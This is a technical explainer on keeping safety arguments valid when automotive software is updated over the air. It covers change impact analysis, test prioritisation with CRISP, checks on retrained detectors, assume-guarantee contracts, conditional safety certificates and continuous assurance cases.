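Reconstructing thousands of links after an update is slow, so it helps to record them during the work. *Using Workflow+ to Assure Safety of Automotive Over-the-Air Software Updates* (Annable, Lawford and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this that McMaster University developed with General Motors.

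Before development starts, safety experts write a template that specifies each task, the data it uses and produces, and the conditions the data must meet. Some conditions are formal, for example that every hazard has at least one safety requirement. Others depend on human judgement, for example that a reviewer has approved the hazard list. Engineers then fill in the template with their results, and the checked conditions support the claims in the safety case.

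If a supplier raises a controller's longest response time from 20 to 35 milliseconds, for example, Workflow+ can flag the timing analysis that used the old figure, the stopping-distance calculation that used the timing analysis, and the test plan based on that distance. A requirement for the interior lights used none of these, so Workflow+ does not flag it. Engineers can then go straight to the tasks that produced or used the affected data.

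Annable and colleagues consider it crucial not to miss an affected item, whereas false alarms mainly waste time. More detailed links should reduce both misses and false alarms. If the map links a whole test report to a whole requirements document, a change to one requirement flags every test, while links between individual requirements and tests flag only a few. *Comprehensive Change Impact Analysis Applied to Advanced Automotive Systems* (Annable, Askarpour and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use these links to analyse changes to vehicles that engineers had previously judged safe.

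The May 2024 slides describe how the method works but give no count of missed items or false alarms. The team was still adding support for families of related cars, as well as a record of which physical component contains each program. That record matters because unrelated programs can interfere with each other if they run on the same processor. Workflow+ can only follow links that someone has put in the template or the data. For example, Workflow+ won't flag the Jeep hazard if nobody recorded how the hybrid controller reacts to a broken message.

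### Using the safety case as the map

Marsha Chechik's group at the University of Toronto starts from the safety case, which it calls an assurance case. The group's short 2024 paper *Evaluation of Automotive OTA Updates Using Assurance Cases*, by Ali Raeisdanaei and others, proposed using assurance cases to help judge over-the-air updates. *Assuring Product Lines of Complex Systems* (Chechik, 2025) explained how the group analyses the effect of a change.

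In her example, the main claim about a driver-assistance system is that the driver immediately regains full control whenever the system raises an alarm. The argument for this claim has a branch for each alarm. An update then removes the alarm for unknown lane markings and adds one for breaking the speed limit.

Engineers first work down from the main claim. They search the new design for alarms again, which shows that one branch is obsolete and another is missing. Then they work up from the evidence, asking whether each old test or proof still supports its claim, and pass the answers up to the main claim. Every part of the safety case ends up with one of three labels:

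- Reuse: the update doesn't affect it.
- Recheck: it may still hold, but somebody has to confirm this.
- Revise: it no longer holds, or something is missing.

This procedure finds gaps in the argument as well as outdated tests. An engineer who only reran the old tests would see every old alarm pass and might never notice that the new alarm had no test. The procedure helps less when the original safety case was incomplete. If the Jeep's argument about drive power omitted telematics, the procedure might label every part of it "reuse".

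### A thousand versions of one car

The analysis so far covers one old version and one new one, but a manufacturer's fleet runs many versions. Chechik gives several reasons: some owners don't install every update, some have poor Wi-Fi, manufacturers send smaller updates more often, and owners change settings and add apps. As with the optional patches for small ECUs, ten updates that owners can accept or refuse give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Seven car models would bring the total to 7,168.

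Repairs create more variants. Volvo's brake recall covers certain cars from model years 2020 to 2024 only if they have had a replacement brake module. Two cars of the same model and year can therefore show the same software version on the screen even though only one has the fault.

If a test suite takes 59 hours for one combination of updates, running it on all 1,024 combinations of ten updates takes about 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years on a single computer. Requiring owners to install the updates in order leaves 11 versions and cuts the time to 27 days. That saving is a strong argument for a fixed order, but an owner who refuses one update then misses every later one, including security patches.

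Another option is to test every pair of settings, since many faults need only two particular settings together. For ten on-off updates, six well-chosen combinations out of the 1,024 possible contain every such pair, but they can miss a fault that needs three settings together. The tests must also put the car in the situation that triggers the fault. The Volvo fault needed a particular brake program, a particular driving mode and a minute and a half of coasting.

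Chechik's group reduces the work by analysing the whole family of cars at once. Each part of the safety case carries a condition stating which cars it applies to, such as "cars with front radar". The three labels then apply to groups of cars. In her example, an update changes the alarm system and adds adaptive cruise control, which works only in cars that have both the alarm system and front radar. The example's six features could give 64 combinations, but its rules allow only 13. Of these, 4 have neither the alarm system nor cruise control, so their evidence can stay. Another 6 have the changed alarm system but not cruise control, and need a recheck. The last 3 have cruise control and need new arguments or evidence.

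The rules exclude 51 combinations. They describe only what the manufacturer allows, so the manufacturer also has to make sure that no car runs a forbidden combination, for instance after a failed installation or a repair with a second-hand part.

### Ranking tests by how narrowly the car passed

Even for one update, the remaining tests can take days. Engineers can start with the tests most likely to fail, or skip some tests. In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) present a method called CRISP for doing both. The team includes Chechik and engineers from General Motors.

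Its main idea is to use the safety margins from tests of the old software. If a car stayed only just within its limits in a test, a small change may push it over, so that test should run first. For a rule that the car must keep at least 20 metres from the vehicle ahead, the margin (usually called robustness) amounts to

f = min (d − 20)

where d is the distance in metres and the minimum covers the whole simulated drive. A car that gets no closer than 25 metres has a margin of 5, and one that never gets closer than 50 metres has a margin of 30. A negative margin means a failed test. CRISP sorts the tests from the smallest margin to the largest. It calculates the margins once, before the update, and can use them again for later updates.

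Bombarda and colleagues simulated adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assist on seven vehicles, from city cars to a pickup truck and a sports car, in 22 scenarios. Seven scenarios came with the original model, three were new stress tests, and twelve copied real roads such as the Pacific Coast Highway. Cruise control had to keep a 20-metre distance from the car ahead, and lane keeping had to hold the car within a metre of the correct position. The suite has 224 tests, 133 for cruise control and 91 for lane keeping, and the old software passed all of them. Running the full suite takes 59 hours according to the paper, but its times for the two parts, about 15 and 9.5 hours, add up to only about 24.5 hours.

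The team then made five updates, one at a time, and compared CRISP with random order and with AP-DISC, an existing method that favours tests with sudden jumps in the output signals. The middle columns of the table show how many tests each method ran before it found a failure. The last column shows how many failures CRISP missed when it left out as many tests as it could.

| Update | Failing tests | CRISP | AP-DISC | Random | Failures missed |
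|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control limited to 10% of braking force | 46 of 133 | 3 | 2 | 3.2 | 7 |
| Following distance cut from 20 to 10 metres, with weaker braking | 23 of 133 | 9 | 3 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Lane keeping limited to 10% of steering | 33 of 91 | 1 | 1 | 4.8 | 6 |
| Lane keeping plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 17 |
| Lane keeping receives a tenth of the road's true curvature | 7 of 91 | 1 | 1 | 13.2 | 0 |

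On this measure AP-DISC did best, with an average of 1.6 tests against 3.0 for CRISP and 5.3 for random order. CRISP did better on a measure of how early all the failures appear:

APFD = 1 − (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₘ) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n)

Here n is the number of tests, m is the number that fail, and T₁ to Tₘ are the positions of the failing tests in the order. A higher score means that failures are found earlier. CRISP averaged 0.74, AP-DISC 0.69 and random order 0.49, though AP-DISC scored highest on two of the five updates. In the statistical comparison, CRISP had about a 55% chance of finding a failure earlier than the other methods, a small advantage over the 50% that would mean no difference.

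A random order does well here because the updates were so drastic that many tests failed. If m of n tests fail, a random order reaches the first failure after (n + 1) / (m + 1) tests on average. For the second update that is 134 / 24, or about 5.6, so CRISP's result of 9 was worse than chance. If only one of the 133 tests could reveal a fault, a random order would need 67 tests on average to find it, and a good ranking would save much more time. None of the five updates shows how CRISP performs in that situation.

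The second update sets the car's following distance to 10 metres, but the test still requires 20. Some of the 23 failures may mean that the test is out of date, or the shorter distance may have been approved by mistake. No ranking can show which is true, but an engineer who had followed the requirement links would have settled this before running any tests.

### What happens when tests are left out

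Ranking tests speeds up debugging. But when the software is good enough to release, no test fails, so the engineers have to run the whole list whatever its order. They can save time at that point only by leaving tests out.

CRISP compares vehicles in the same scenario. If the difference between the largest and smallest margins is no more than a chosen threshold, it treats the vehicles as similar and tests only the one with the smallest margin. On the Pacific Coast Highway, the seven vehicles' margins differed by at most 0.94, below the threshold of 5, so CRISP tested only the pickup truck and took its result as valid for the other six.

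With low thresholds, CRISP still found every failure from the two cruise control updates. For lane keeping in general, the team found no threshold that saved time without missing failures. At the highest thresholds, CRISP saved an average of 3.3 hours per update and found 78.8% of the failures.

CRISP did worse than that average on the fourth update, missing 17 of 25 failures (68%). In those scenarios, the chosen vehicle passed but at least one other failed. Shorter planning evidently affected the vehicles differently, so the vehicle closest to the limit before the update was no longer the most likely to fail. The scoring is also lenient, because a skipped test counts as a detected failure if the chosen vehicle fails.

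The reported savings are hard to reconcile with the method. At the highest threshold, CRISP runs one vehicle per scenario instead of seven, and the paper treats all tests as taking about the same time. This should save 86% of the running time, but the reported savings are 26% to 30%. A manufacturer should measure the savings on its own tests before planning a release schedule around them.

Bombarda and colleagues conclude that CRISP works best when the old margins still predict the new behaviour well and different vehicles behave alike in the same scenario. Before the update, engineers can check the second condition on the old software, but they can't fully check the first without running the tests they had hoped to skip. As a compromise, they can run a random sample of the skipped tests after each update, then run the full suite if any sampled test fails while its representative passes.

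Margins also reveal little about the Jeep and Volvo faults. A car can keep a perfect distance from the vehicle ahead until a processor resets, so its margin gives no warning. If the suite contains no test of a long downhill coast, CRISP cannot rank one. Engineers have to find such situations through impact analysis and write new tests for them.

### When the update is a retrained model

CRISP's five updates changed the settings of a conventional controller. Retraining a learned model, such as a pedestrian detector, can by contrast adjust millions of numbers at once, and engineers usually can't identify the ones responsible for recognising cyclists at night. Impact analysis still shows which functions use the detector, but not in which situations they will behave differently. Engineers therefore need to recheck nearly all the evidence about the detector's performance.

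Average scores can hide new errors. In this invented example, engineers test an old and a new detector on the same 100,000 images of pedestrians.

| Images | Number | Missed by old model | Missed by new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults by day | 80,000 | 4,800 (6%) | 3,600 (4.5%) |
| Adults at night | 18,000 | 2,000 (11%) | 1,800 (10%) |
| Children at dusk | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 600 (30%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 7,000 (7%) | 6,000 (6%) |

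Both models meet SMIRK's limit of a 7% miss rate. The new model is better overall, but it is three times as likely as the old one to miss a child at dusk. Separate limits for each group would reveal this, but only for groups that someone has defined.

Comparing the models image by image doesn't depend on such groups. The change in total errors follows

new errors = old errors − repaired + newly broken

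A drop from 7,000 to 6,000 failures could mean that the update repaired 1,000 cases and broke none, or that it repaired 4,000 and broke 3,000. Machine-learning engineers call the newly broken cases negative flips. They can collect these images, look for patterns and check whether any involves a hazard. Many will be harmless, such as one involving a distant pedestrian behind a fence, and a rule that forbids every negative flip would block almost any retrained model.

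The order of the errors also matters. Suppose the old model misses the pedestrian in 70 of 1,000 consecutive images, spread evenly, and the new one misses 60, in 12 runs of five. At ten images a second, each run lasts half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. SMIRK's requirement for repeated misses is that at least 99% of five-image sequences contain no more than one miss. The old model never misses more than one image in a sequence, but the new one does in 84 of 996 sequences, or about 8%, so it fails the requirement despite missing fewer images overall.

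Other software may also depend on the old model's consistent errors. If the old detector placed pedestrians half a metre too close, engineers may have tuned the braking software to compensate. With a more accurate detector, the car would then brake later than before. A test of the detector alone would show only an improvement, so engineers also have to test the whole car in simulation, where each braking decision changes what the camera records next.

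Skipping tests after retraining is hard to justify, because margins from the old model may no longer indicate where the new one is weak. It is safer to run every test, along with a growing collection of situations that earlier versions got wrong. Developers will want to add these situations to the training data, since this is often the quickest way to fix the failures. The model may then pass because it has memorised the images, so the testers need examples the developers have never used of the same situations.

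## Contracts between vehicle components and remote services

Repeating every test on the whole car after each update is impractical, although it is practical for a single detector. Engineers can reduce the work by recording what each component needs from its surroundings and what it provides. If a new component fits the old one's record, they can focus on testing that component and test less of the rest of the car.

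### Assumptions and guarantees

Such a record is a contract, which engineers write as a pair

C = (A, G)

where A stands for the assumptions, the conditions in which the component has to work, and G for the guarantees, what it delivers in those conditions. Benveniste, Nickovic and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for system design*, gave the theory a unified treatment. A component satisfies its contract if G holds whenever A holds. When A fails, the contract requires nothing. A detector with a daylight contract can miss every pedestrian at night without breaking it, so some other part of the car has to guarantee that nobody relies on the detector at night.

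A replacement with the contract (A′, G′) may assume no more than the old component and must guarantee no less. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives this refinement rule as

A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G

The symbols may look the wrong way round. A is the set of situations the component can cope with, so a larger set means that it assumes less. G is the set of behaviours the contract allows, so a smaller set means a stricter guarantee. (Strictly, the rule applies after engineers add every behaviour outside A to G, because the contract allows anything there.)

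Suppose a detector's contract assumes at least 5 lux of light and guarantees that it will report any pedestrian within 60 metres in at most 100 milliseconds. Its replacement has the same range and light requirement but takes up to 120 milliseconds. The replacement fails the rule because its contract allows a response after 110 milliseconds, which the old contract forbids. A detector that responded in 80 milliseconds but needed 20 lux would also fail.

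The extra 20 milliseconds can cause a collision. Suppose the braking function assumes that a report arrives within 100 milliseconds, and guarantees that a car at 50 km/h stops within 17.5 metres of the point where a pedestrian comes into view. The car travels 1.39 metres before the report arrives and 16.07 metres while braking at 6 m/s², a total of 17.46 metres. With the new detector, it needs 17.74 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 6 km/h. The engineers can speed up the detector or change the braking contract by limiting the car to 49 km/h. If they change the contract, they have to check every component that relied on braking from 50 km/h.

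For two connected components, the combined contract is

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The last term removes the assumptions that the components meet for each other. With the old detector, the 100-millisecond assumption disappears from the combined contract because the detector guarantees it. The 5-lux assumption remains, and something outside the pair has to meet it.

### Three updates to a cruise control

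*Lifecycle Management of Automotive Safety-Critical Over the Air Updates* (Guissouma, Hohl and colleagues, 2022) describes a complete update process built around contracts. Its demonstrator, UPDATER, combines a back end with real control units that drive a simulated car. The team used it to update an adaptive cruise control with emergency braking, which came in 48 variants with different radars, software versions and optional features.

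At the back end, a tool checks whether the changed contracts still refine those of the larger components they belong to. The new software then drives in simulation while monitoring programs compare its behaviour with the contracts. Before sending the update, the server compares the car's hardware and software with the configurations the update supports.

In the car, an update client unpacks and installs the software. A monitor then compares the component's inputs and outputs with its contract while the car drives, because some properties, such as precise timing, can only be observed in operation. The monitor calculates a margin like the one CRISP uses to rank tests. The car reports violations to the developers and, if necessary, can restore the previous version or reduce the function.

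| Update | Reason | Contract | Refinement checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | The controller requested accelerations outside the range −3.5 to 2 m/s² | Unchanged | None |
| Adaptive | An invented law limits speed to 120 km/h | Changed for cruise mode | 10, in 12.81 seconds |
| Perfective | The car switched too often between throttle and brake behind another car | Changed for the switching component | 16, in 17.14 seconds |

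All three updates worked in simulation. Checking every contract of all 48 variants would have taken 37 minutes, so the method saved most of that time. But the saving is small compared with the days that a suite of driving tests can take.

The corrective update needed no refinement checks because its contract stayed the same, and these checks compare contracts without examining code. Volvo's faulty brake software could also have passed without a refinement check, since nobody had changed the requirement that pressing the pedal slows the car. Only tests or monitors can find such an error, and only if the car reaches the faulty state.

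A contract can also be too weak to ensure safety. UPDATER's top-level contract requires the system to respond to radar data with either the throttle or the brake after some delay. A car that accelerates towards an obstacle satisfies this contract, so safety depends on stricter contracts at lower levels. Guissouma and colleagues also warn that their contracts cover only safety properties, so developers still need ordinary unit, integration and regression tests. They did not use data from a real fleet.

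### UP2DATE and its successor

UP2DATE, a European research project that ended in December 2022, applied contracts to computers that run safety functions next to less critical software. Its architecture consists of a server, a powerful gateway computer in the vehicle, and smaller controllers behind the gateway. A hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated partitions, separates the functions on the gateway. DLR's *Modular online update and upgrades for safety-criticality systems* describes the process:

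1. The designer writes contracts for the update's timing and for resources such as memory.
2. The server tests the update against these contracts and generates monitors from them.
3. The vehicle checks compatibility and resources again, using its actual configuration and state of health, and then installs the update.
4. The monitors watch the running software, and the vehicle reports rare events to the manufacturer.

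The check in the vehicle can find differences that the server's records miss, such as a part that a workshop replaced.

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* records that the project integrated its technology into railway, automotive and research cases, the last with a pedestrian detector. The partners also defended the architecture in front of a certification authority, which does not amount to certification. The report lists 32 results, including software and demonstrators, but gives no error rates or measured savings.

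UP2DATE's safety analysis also dealt with an easier case than a driverless car. *Safety and Security Concept for Software Updates on Mixed-criticality Systems* (Mugarza, Yarza and colleagues) treats the whole automotive case as fail-safe, meaning that it can always move to a safe state, for instance when monitoring data are missing. That assumption doesn't suit a robotaxi on an elevated road with no shoulder.

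The successor, UP2DATE4SDV, started in 2025 and is still mostly plans. *Multi-Partner Project*, by Nitsche, Uven and colleagues, describes a system that would update the vehicle and cloud parts of a function together and move running tasks between them. It would test each new combination virtually before changing the vehicle. The project can build on L4Re, an operating system that has already passed a safety certification, but it still has to add the software containers needed for modular updates.

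The partners plan two demonstrators. The first connects inexpensive Raspberry Pi and Nvidia Orin computers to a driving simulator, and should show one computer being replaced with a more powerful one while the others keep working. The second uses automotive controllers on a test bench, with scenarios such as adding a lidar (a laser distance sensor) or changing the perception software's settings to suit the weather. Moving tasks between computers will make timing contracts harder to keep. A detector that returns a result in 100 milliseconds on the car's computer will miss its deadline in the cloud if the network adds another 200 milliseconds.

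### A contract with a server

A contract can also connect a car to a server, although 5GAA's *Safety treatment in V2X applications* (2021) notes that ISO 26262 covers only the vehicle. *Model-Driven Data Contracts for Digital Twin Services* (2026) uses contracts that state assumptions about a service's input data and guarantees about its output. Engineers can check before deployment whether the source's guarantees imply the consumer's assumptions, and generate run-time monitors from the same contracts. TM4CAD's *Traffic Management for Connected and Automated Driving* specifies information for automated vehicles by its content, timing, quality and governance. A contract for a service that reports road friction might use the same headings, as in this invented example.

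| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The car sends its position to within 5 metres and its direction of travel |
| Content | The lowest friction value in each 100-metre stretch of road |
| Timing | The underlying measurements are at most ten minutes old |
| Quality | At most one value in 100,000 is too high by more than 0.1 |
| Governance | The operator gives 30 days' notice before changing the program, the rules or the learned model |

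The operator also has to know what the car does with the data, and 5GAA compares two ways of exchanging this information. In a handshake, the car transmits its intended use, and the sender can decline if its data are not good enough. In a broadcast, the sender transmits the same data to everyone without making any commitment. A handshake is closer to a contract, but takes longer and adds complexity. Senders may also refuse liability for statements about the quality of their data.

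### Certificates with conditions

A fixed contract works poorly when data quality changes during a journey. Writing it for the worst case prevents the car from ever benefiting from good data, but a contract that assumes good data soon fails. Schneider and Trapp developed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, for this problem. Fraunhofer IESE's *ConSerts* presents them as a way to assure systems that connect to each other and to the cloud while running, in combinations nobody can fully predict.

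Safety experts write and check a ConSert during development. It lists several possible guarantees from best to worst, with a logical condition for each. A condition can require a guarantee from another system or evidence that the car collects itself, such as the age of a message. The car evaluates the conditions as it drives and selects the best guarantee that currently holds. The experts have settled the safety argument beforehand, so the car only determines which part applies.

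Here is an invented ConSert for a motorway car that uses a cloud service to learn about obstacles.

| Cloud data | Condition | Permitted driving mode |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | The service guarantees, at ASIL C, to report every stationary obstacle within 250 metres, AND the newest message is at most one second old, AND the car knows its position to within a metre | Up to 130 km/h |
| Medium quality | The messages are authentic AND at most one second old, but have no integrity level | Up to 90 km/h, slowing to 60 km/h when the service reports a hazard |
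| Low quality | The car's own sensors work | Up to 90 km/h, ignoring the service |

The 250-metre figure is based on the stopping distance. At 130 km/h, the car travels 54 metres during a message age of one second and a reaction time of half a second. Braking at 3.5 m/s² takes another 186 metres, so the car needs 240 metres in total.

Medium-quality cloud data can slow the car but never speed it up. Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal, in *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System*, simulated this mode with a stationary hazard that the car's own sensors detected from about 75 metres. Without cloud data, on detection the car had 3.1 seconds until a collision and needed an average deceleration of 3.3 m/s². With an accurate early warning, it had already slowed to 60 km/h, so it had 4.5 seconds and needed 1.3 m/s². When the hazard was 50 metres closer than reported, the car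 had 3.7 seconds and needed 2.0 m/s².

Hasan and colleagues ran each case ten times on a single lane with no other moving traffic. They argue that a false warning adds no risk of a rear-end collision because the car slows gently, but they did not test this in simulation.

A ConSert also has to account for the change from one mode to another. If the high-quality data stop, the last message still covers at least 214 metres of road ahead. Slowing gently from 130 to 90 km/h takes 170 metres, so 214 metres is enough unless something enters the road in the meantime.

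The program that evaluates the certificate needs high integrity, because an error in it could allow the vehicle to drive at 130 km/h on poor data. The car maker and the service operator also have to agree on what counts as a stationary obstacle. If only the car maker counts a tyre on the road as an obstacle, the condition can be true while a tyre is blocking the road.

### A change on the server

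Suppose the operator of the friction service starts reporting the average value for each 100-metre stretch instead of the lowest. On a stretch with 90 dry metres at a friction of 0.8 and 10 icy metres at 0.1, the reported value rises from 0.1 to 0.73. The message keeps its format and passes every check in the car. The operator may regard the change as an improvement, since the new value is closer to the actual friction on most of the stretch.

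The new service breaks the contract, but somebody has to notice. Car makers and operators have three main defences.

| Defence | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | The car requests the service version that its maker tested, and the operator keeps that version running | Changes in live data, or in parts that the version number does not cover |
| Compatibility tests | The operator replays recorded requests to the new version and compares the answers before releasing it | Situations missing from the recordings |
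| Run-time monitoring | The car or the back end checks live answers against the contract | Errors that nothing can measure in time |

Version pinning is the only one of the three that keeps the old behaviour in place, and attestation can help show that the operator runs the pinned version. But old versions keep their security holes, and supporting them costs money. If 11 releases of the car's software and four versions of the service are in use, the companies have 44 combinations to test, and an emergency fix to the service may need four separate patches.

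Compatibility tests easily find the averaging error if the recordings include a short patch of ice. A comparison of average answers could miss it, because friction on most roads varies little over 100 metres. The operator should examine every answer that changes in the dangerous direction, much as engineers do with negative flips after retraining a detector.

Monitoring in the car finds this error too late, when the tyres are already on the ice. The back end can find it earlier by regularly sending the live service test requests with frozen input data and known answers. If an answer changes, the program, its rules or its model has changed. Errors in the live weather data need other checks, such as comparison with measurements from cars that have just driven the road.

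5GAA also suggests that senders announce changes to their trust-related properties. This helps only if the operator recognises that a change matters, and the operator in the example may see no reason to announce that its average has become more accurate. A sensible approach is to pin the versions of the program, rules and model, test compatibility before moving the cars to a new version, and monitor whatever has to stay live.

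### Why uptime is not enough

Cloud suppliers commonly promise availability, the share of time in which a service responds. An availability of 99.9% allows 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The service can be down for all 43 minutes during one snowstorm and still meet its target. If it misses the target, the customer typically receives a refund, which does not help the cars that were on the road during the outage.

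Availability also does not measure whether the answers are right. The averaging service could respond to every request within 50 milliseconds and have 100% availability. A service that stops responding for seven hours a month has only about 99% availability, but it can be the safer choice if its answers are reliable and the car handles the outages well.

A safety guarantee would instead limit how often the service gives a dangerously wrong answer without marking it as invalid. It would also include a time limit for the operator to withdraw bad data, the conditions in which the limits apply, and evidence for each figure. Car makers still need the availability promise, because frequent outages cause frequent fallbacks, each of which carries some risk.

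### Assumptions nobody wrote down

The contract method fails when a component depends on something that its contract omits. The Jeep's hybrid controller probably depended on complete messages from the telematics unit. If the controller's contract didn't state this, a new telematics program that sometimes sends incomplete messages would pass the refinement check, and no monitor would detect them.

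Such gaps seem to be common. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) sorts the assumptions behind guarantees for cyber-physical systems (computer-controlled machines). Assumptions about perception appear less often with safety guarantees than with guarantees about performance or feasibility. Many analyses also seem to rely on accurate sensors without listing this as an assumption.

Fault injection can reveal assumptions missing from a component's contract. If a disturbed input makes the component break its guarantee, its developers have to add an assumption to the contract or make the component more robust.

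### Programs that slow each other down

Software contracts usually describe what passes between components through their interfaces. Two programs on the same chip can also affect each other through shared memory and caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data. For example, a new infotainment program could increase the running time of an unchanged pedestrian detector from 100 milliseconds to 120.

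Dividing the cache between programs does not always solve this. *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) measured the effect on Nvidia's Orin, the chip family that UP2DATE4SDV has chosen for its first demonstrator. A vision program slowed down more with some ways of dividing the cache than with no division. The likely reason is that all the cores also share another cache, which the test could not divide. Running the competing programs on separate groups of cores almost eliminated the slowdown.

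Learned detectors often run on graphics processors, where such effects are also hard to calculate. *Mosaic* (2026) finds that formulas can describe how programs compete for a graphics processor's computing units, but work poorly for shared memory and caches. Engineers often rely on measurements or very cautious margins. *A Per-Access Upper Bound for Shared-Resource Interference in Direct-Mapped Multicore Architectures* (2026) derives a strict upper limit, but the limit applies to a real chip only if someone separately shows that the chip matches the paper's model.

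A timing guarantee therefore holds only for a particular combination of programs on a particular chip. Agirre, in *Safe and secure software updates on high-performance embedded systems*, concludes that engineers have to analyse these dependencies together with the final software setup. This makes contracts less useful, because adding one program can mean measuring the others again. Reserving processor cores and memory for safety functions reduces this work but leaves some hardware idle.

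### Guarantees that hold most of the time

Nobody can guarantee that a learned detector will find every pedestrian within 60 metres. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a partial solution, the perception contract, which sets bounds on the detector's errors. The paper reports that engineers can build such contracts from data and use them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. The proof holds as long as the errors stay within the bounds, and the only evidence that they do comes from tests.

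*ScenicProver* (2025) uses the probability that a component satisfies its contract over a given mix of situations, so the result depends on the mix. Suppose a contract allows a detector to miss at most 3% of pedestrians, and the detector misses 2% in dry weather and 10% in rain. If it rains 10% of the time, the detector misses 2.8% overall and satisfies the contract. Where it rains 40% of the time, the same detector misses 5.2% and breaks the contract. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore combines the safety proof with a check of whether the proof's assumptions hold where the system operates.

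A contract that gives a separate guarantee for each situation is less sensitive to the mix of situations. In *CUBICS* (2026), each component's contract states how far engineers can trust it in a given situation, such as rain with little wind, based on the available evidence. The next component can use this as evidence for its own assumptions. A ConSert could then permit a higher speed in dry weather than in rain. The refinement rule would also apply to each situation separately, so a new detector could not offset more misses in rain with fewer in dry weather.

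Combining statistical guarantees is harder than combining fixed ones. Suppose the car's detector and a roadside camera each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. If the same fog blinds both, they may fail together as often as once in 100. The contracts are the same either way, so engineers need separate evidence about how often the components fail at the same time.

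## Keeping the safety argument valid from one release to the next

After an update, engineers may have new contracts and test results, but the safety case still contains the reasoning they wrote for the previous release. They have to check whether that reasoning still holds. Repeating the old tests is enough only if the update did not affect the rest of the argument.

### One claim and three updates

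The braking example from the discussion of contracts makes a small safety case:

- Main claim: from 50 km/h, the car stops within 17.5 metres of the point where a pedestrian comes into view.
- Claim about detection: the detector reports the pedestrian within 100 milliseconds. The evidence is a timing test of detector version 7.
- Claim about braking: the car slows by at least 6 m/s². The evidence is a track test, and the assumption is that the car has no trailer.
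- Argument: the car travels 1.39 metres before the report and 16.07 metres while braking, a total of 17.46 metres.

Three different updates damage this case in different ways.

| Update | Damage | What happens when engineers repeat the old tests |
|---|---|---|
| Version 8 of the detector replaces version 7 | Stale evidence: the timing test describes software that the car no longer runs | The new results repair the case if version 8 is fast enough |
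| Emergency braking now also works with a trailer | Broken assumption: the track test did not include a trailer | The car passes again, still without a trailer |
| Emergency braking now works up to 60 km/h | Unsupported conclusion: the argument was only for 50 km/h | Both tests pass, but the car needs 24.8 metres to stop from 60 km/h |

Suppose the car weighs 1,800 kg, the trailer weighs 750 kg and has no brakes, and the car brakes with the same force as before. The deceleration drops to 4.2 m/s² and the stopping distance from 50 km/h grows to about 24 metres. The engineers need a different brake test, and probably a different claim. For the 60 km/h update, neither old test can help, because both of the lower claims are still true.

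A safety case can also go out of date while the car stays the same. According to *VerSACE*, KTH's description of a Swedish research project, the assumptions behind a case written before the car is sold may not hold over time, partly because traffic changes.

### Writing the argument along with the software

Warg, Blom and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Deployment for Dependable Systems with Continuous Assurance Cases*, proposed continuous assurance cases as a way to keep up with frequent releases. Engineers revise the safety argument with each iteration of the product, and assessors examine each revision instead of waiting for the finished case. The method combines contracts with a safety case divided into modules, one for each component. According to *The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, a literature review by Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), the top level of the case contains only the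 hazard analysis and its validation, with links to the modules below, and a change inside a component does not affect that level as long as the component still meets its contract.

Detector version 8 would therefore reopen only the detector's module. The trailer update would conflict with an assumption in the braking module, and engineers would notice the conflict if someone had written the assumption down. Because they start the safety argument when development starts, they could plan the trailer tests before building the feature. Modules also save work across a range of cars. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) describes a method in which engineers assure each component once and combine the modules for each variant.

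Cassel and colleagues want to build the safety case inside the continuous integration pipeline, the automated process that builds and tests software whenever a programmer submits a change. An information model would describe the driving system in a formal language, from its overall functions down to hardware and software. Tools would use the model to find what a change affects and to generate a new safety case for every release. Developers would also plan which data to collect from cars on the road, so that later releases have the evidence they need. The paper is a research agenda without results, and it doesn't specify what should block a release or who should approve one.

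*Safety Factories* (Cârlan, Ratiu and Wagner, 2025) proposes that the pipeline run a "safety build" alongside the software build and block a release if the safety build fails. The safety build succeeds only if every claim has sufficient evidence. During development, engineers may put known gaps on a list of temporary exceptions, which stay visible until somebody closes them. Independent assessors could help decide which checks to include.

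A release gate that combines these ideas might look like this.

| Check | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| All evidence comes from the software in this release, or has a written reason why it still applies | A tool finds the exceptions and an engineer judges the reasons |
| Every assumption in one module has a matching guarantee elsewhere | A tool for formal contracts, an engineer for the others |
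| No temporary exception is still open | A tool |
| Each changed argument supports its conclusion | An engineer who did not write it |
| The case as a whole is convincing | An independent assessor |

The final safety assessment can't move into the development team. The literature review describes SafeScrum, a method that adds a "quality assurer" with safety knowledge to the team but leaves the final assessment to someone from another organisation. Continuous assessment makes this separation harder to maintain, because an assessor who comments on every draft gradually becomes a co-author. One remedy is to have a second assessor, who has not seen the drafts, examine some of the releases.

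Progress towards industrial use has been slow. Vinnova's *SALIENCE4CAV* describes a Swedish project that ran from 2021 to 2023, produced 15 publications and developed methods mainly at a theoretical level. In June 2026, KTH still described current safety assurance as often slow and dependent on manual assessment. Its new project with Volvo Cars, Traton and others runs until 2028 and aims to partially automate safety cases.

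### A parking system's safety case as logic rules

Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, tried out such automation on a valet parking system. The system has a path planner, an object detector and a controller with an emergency brake. Its main safety requirement is that a moving car must not collide with a pedestrian.

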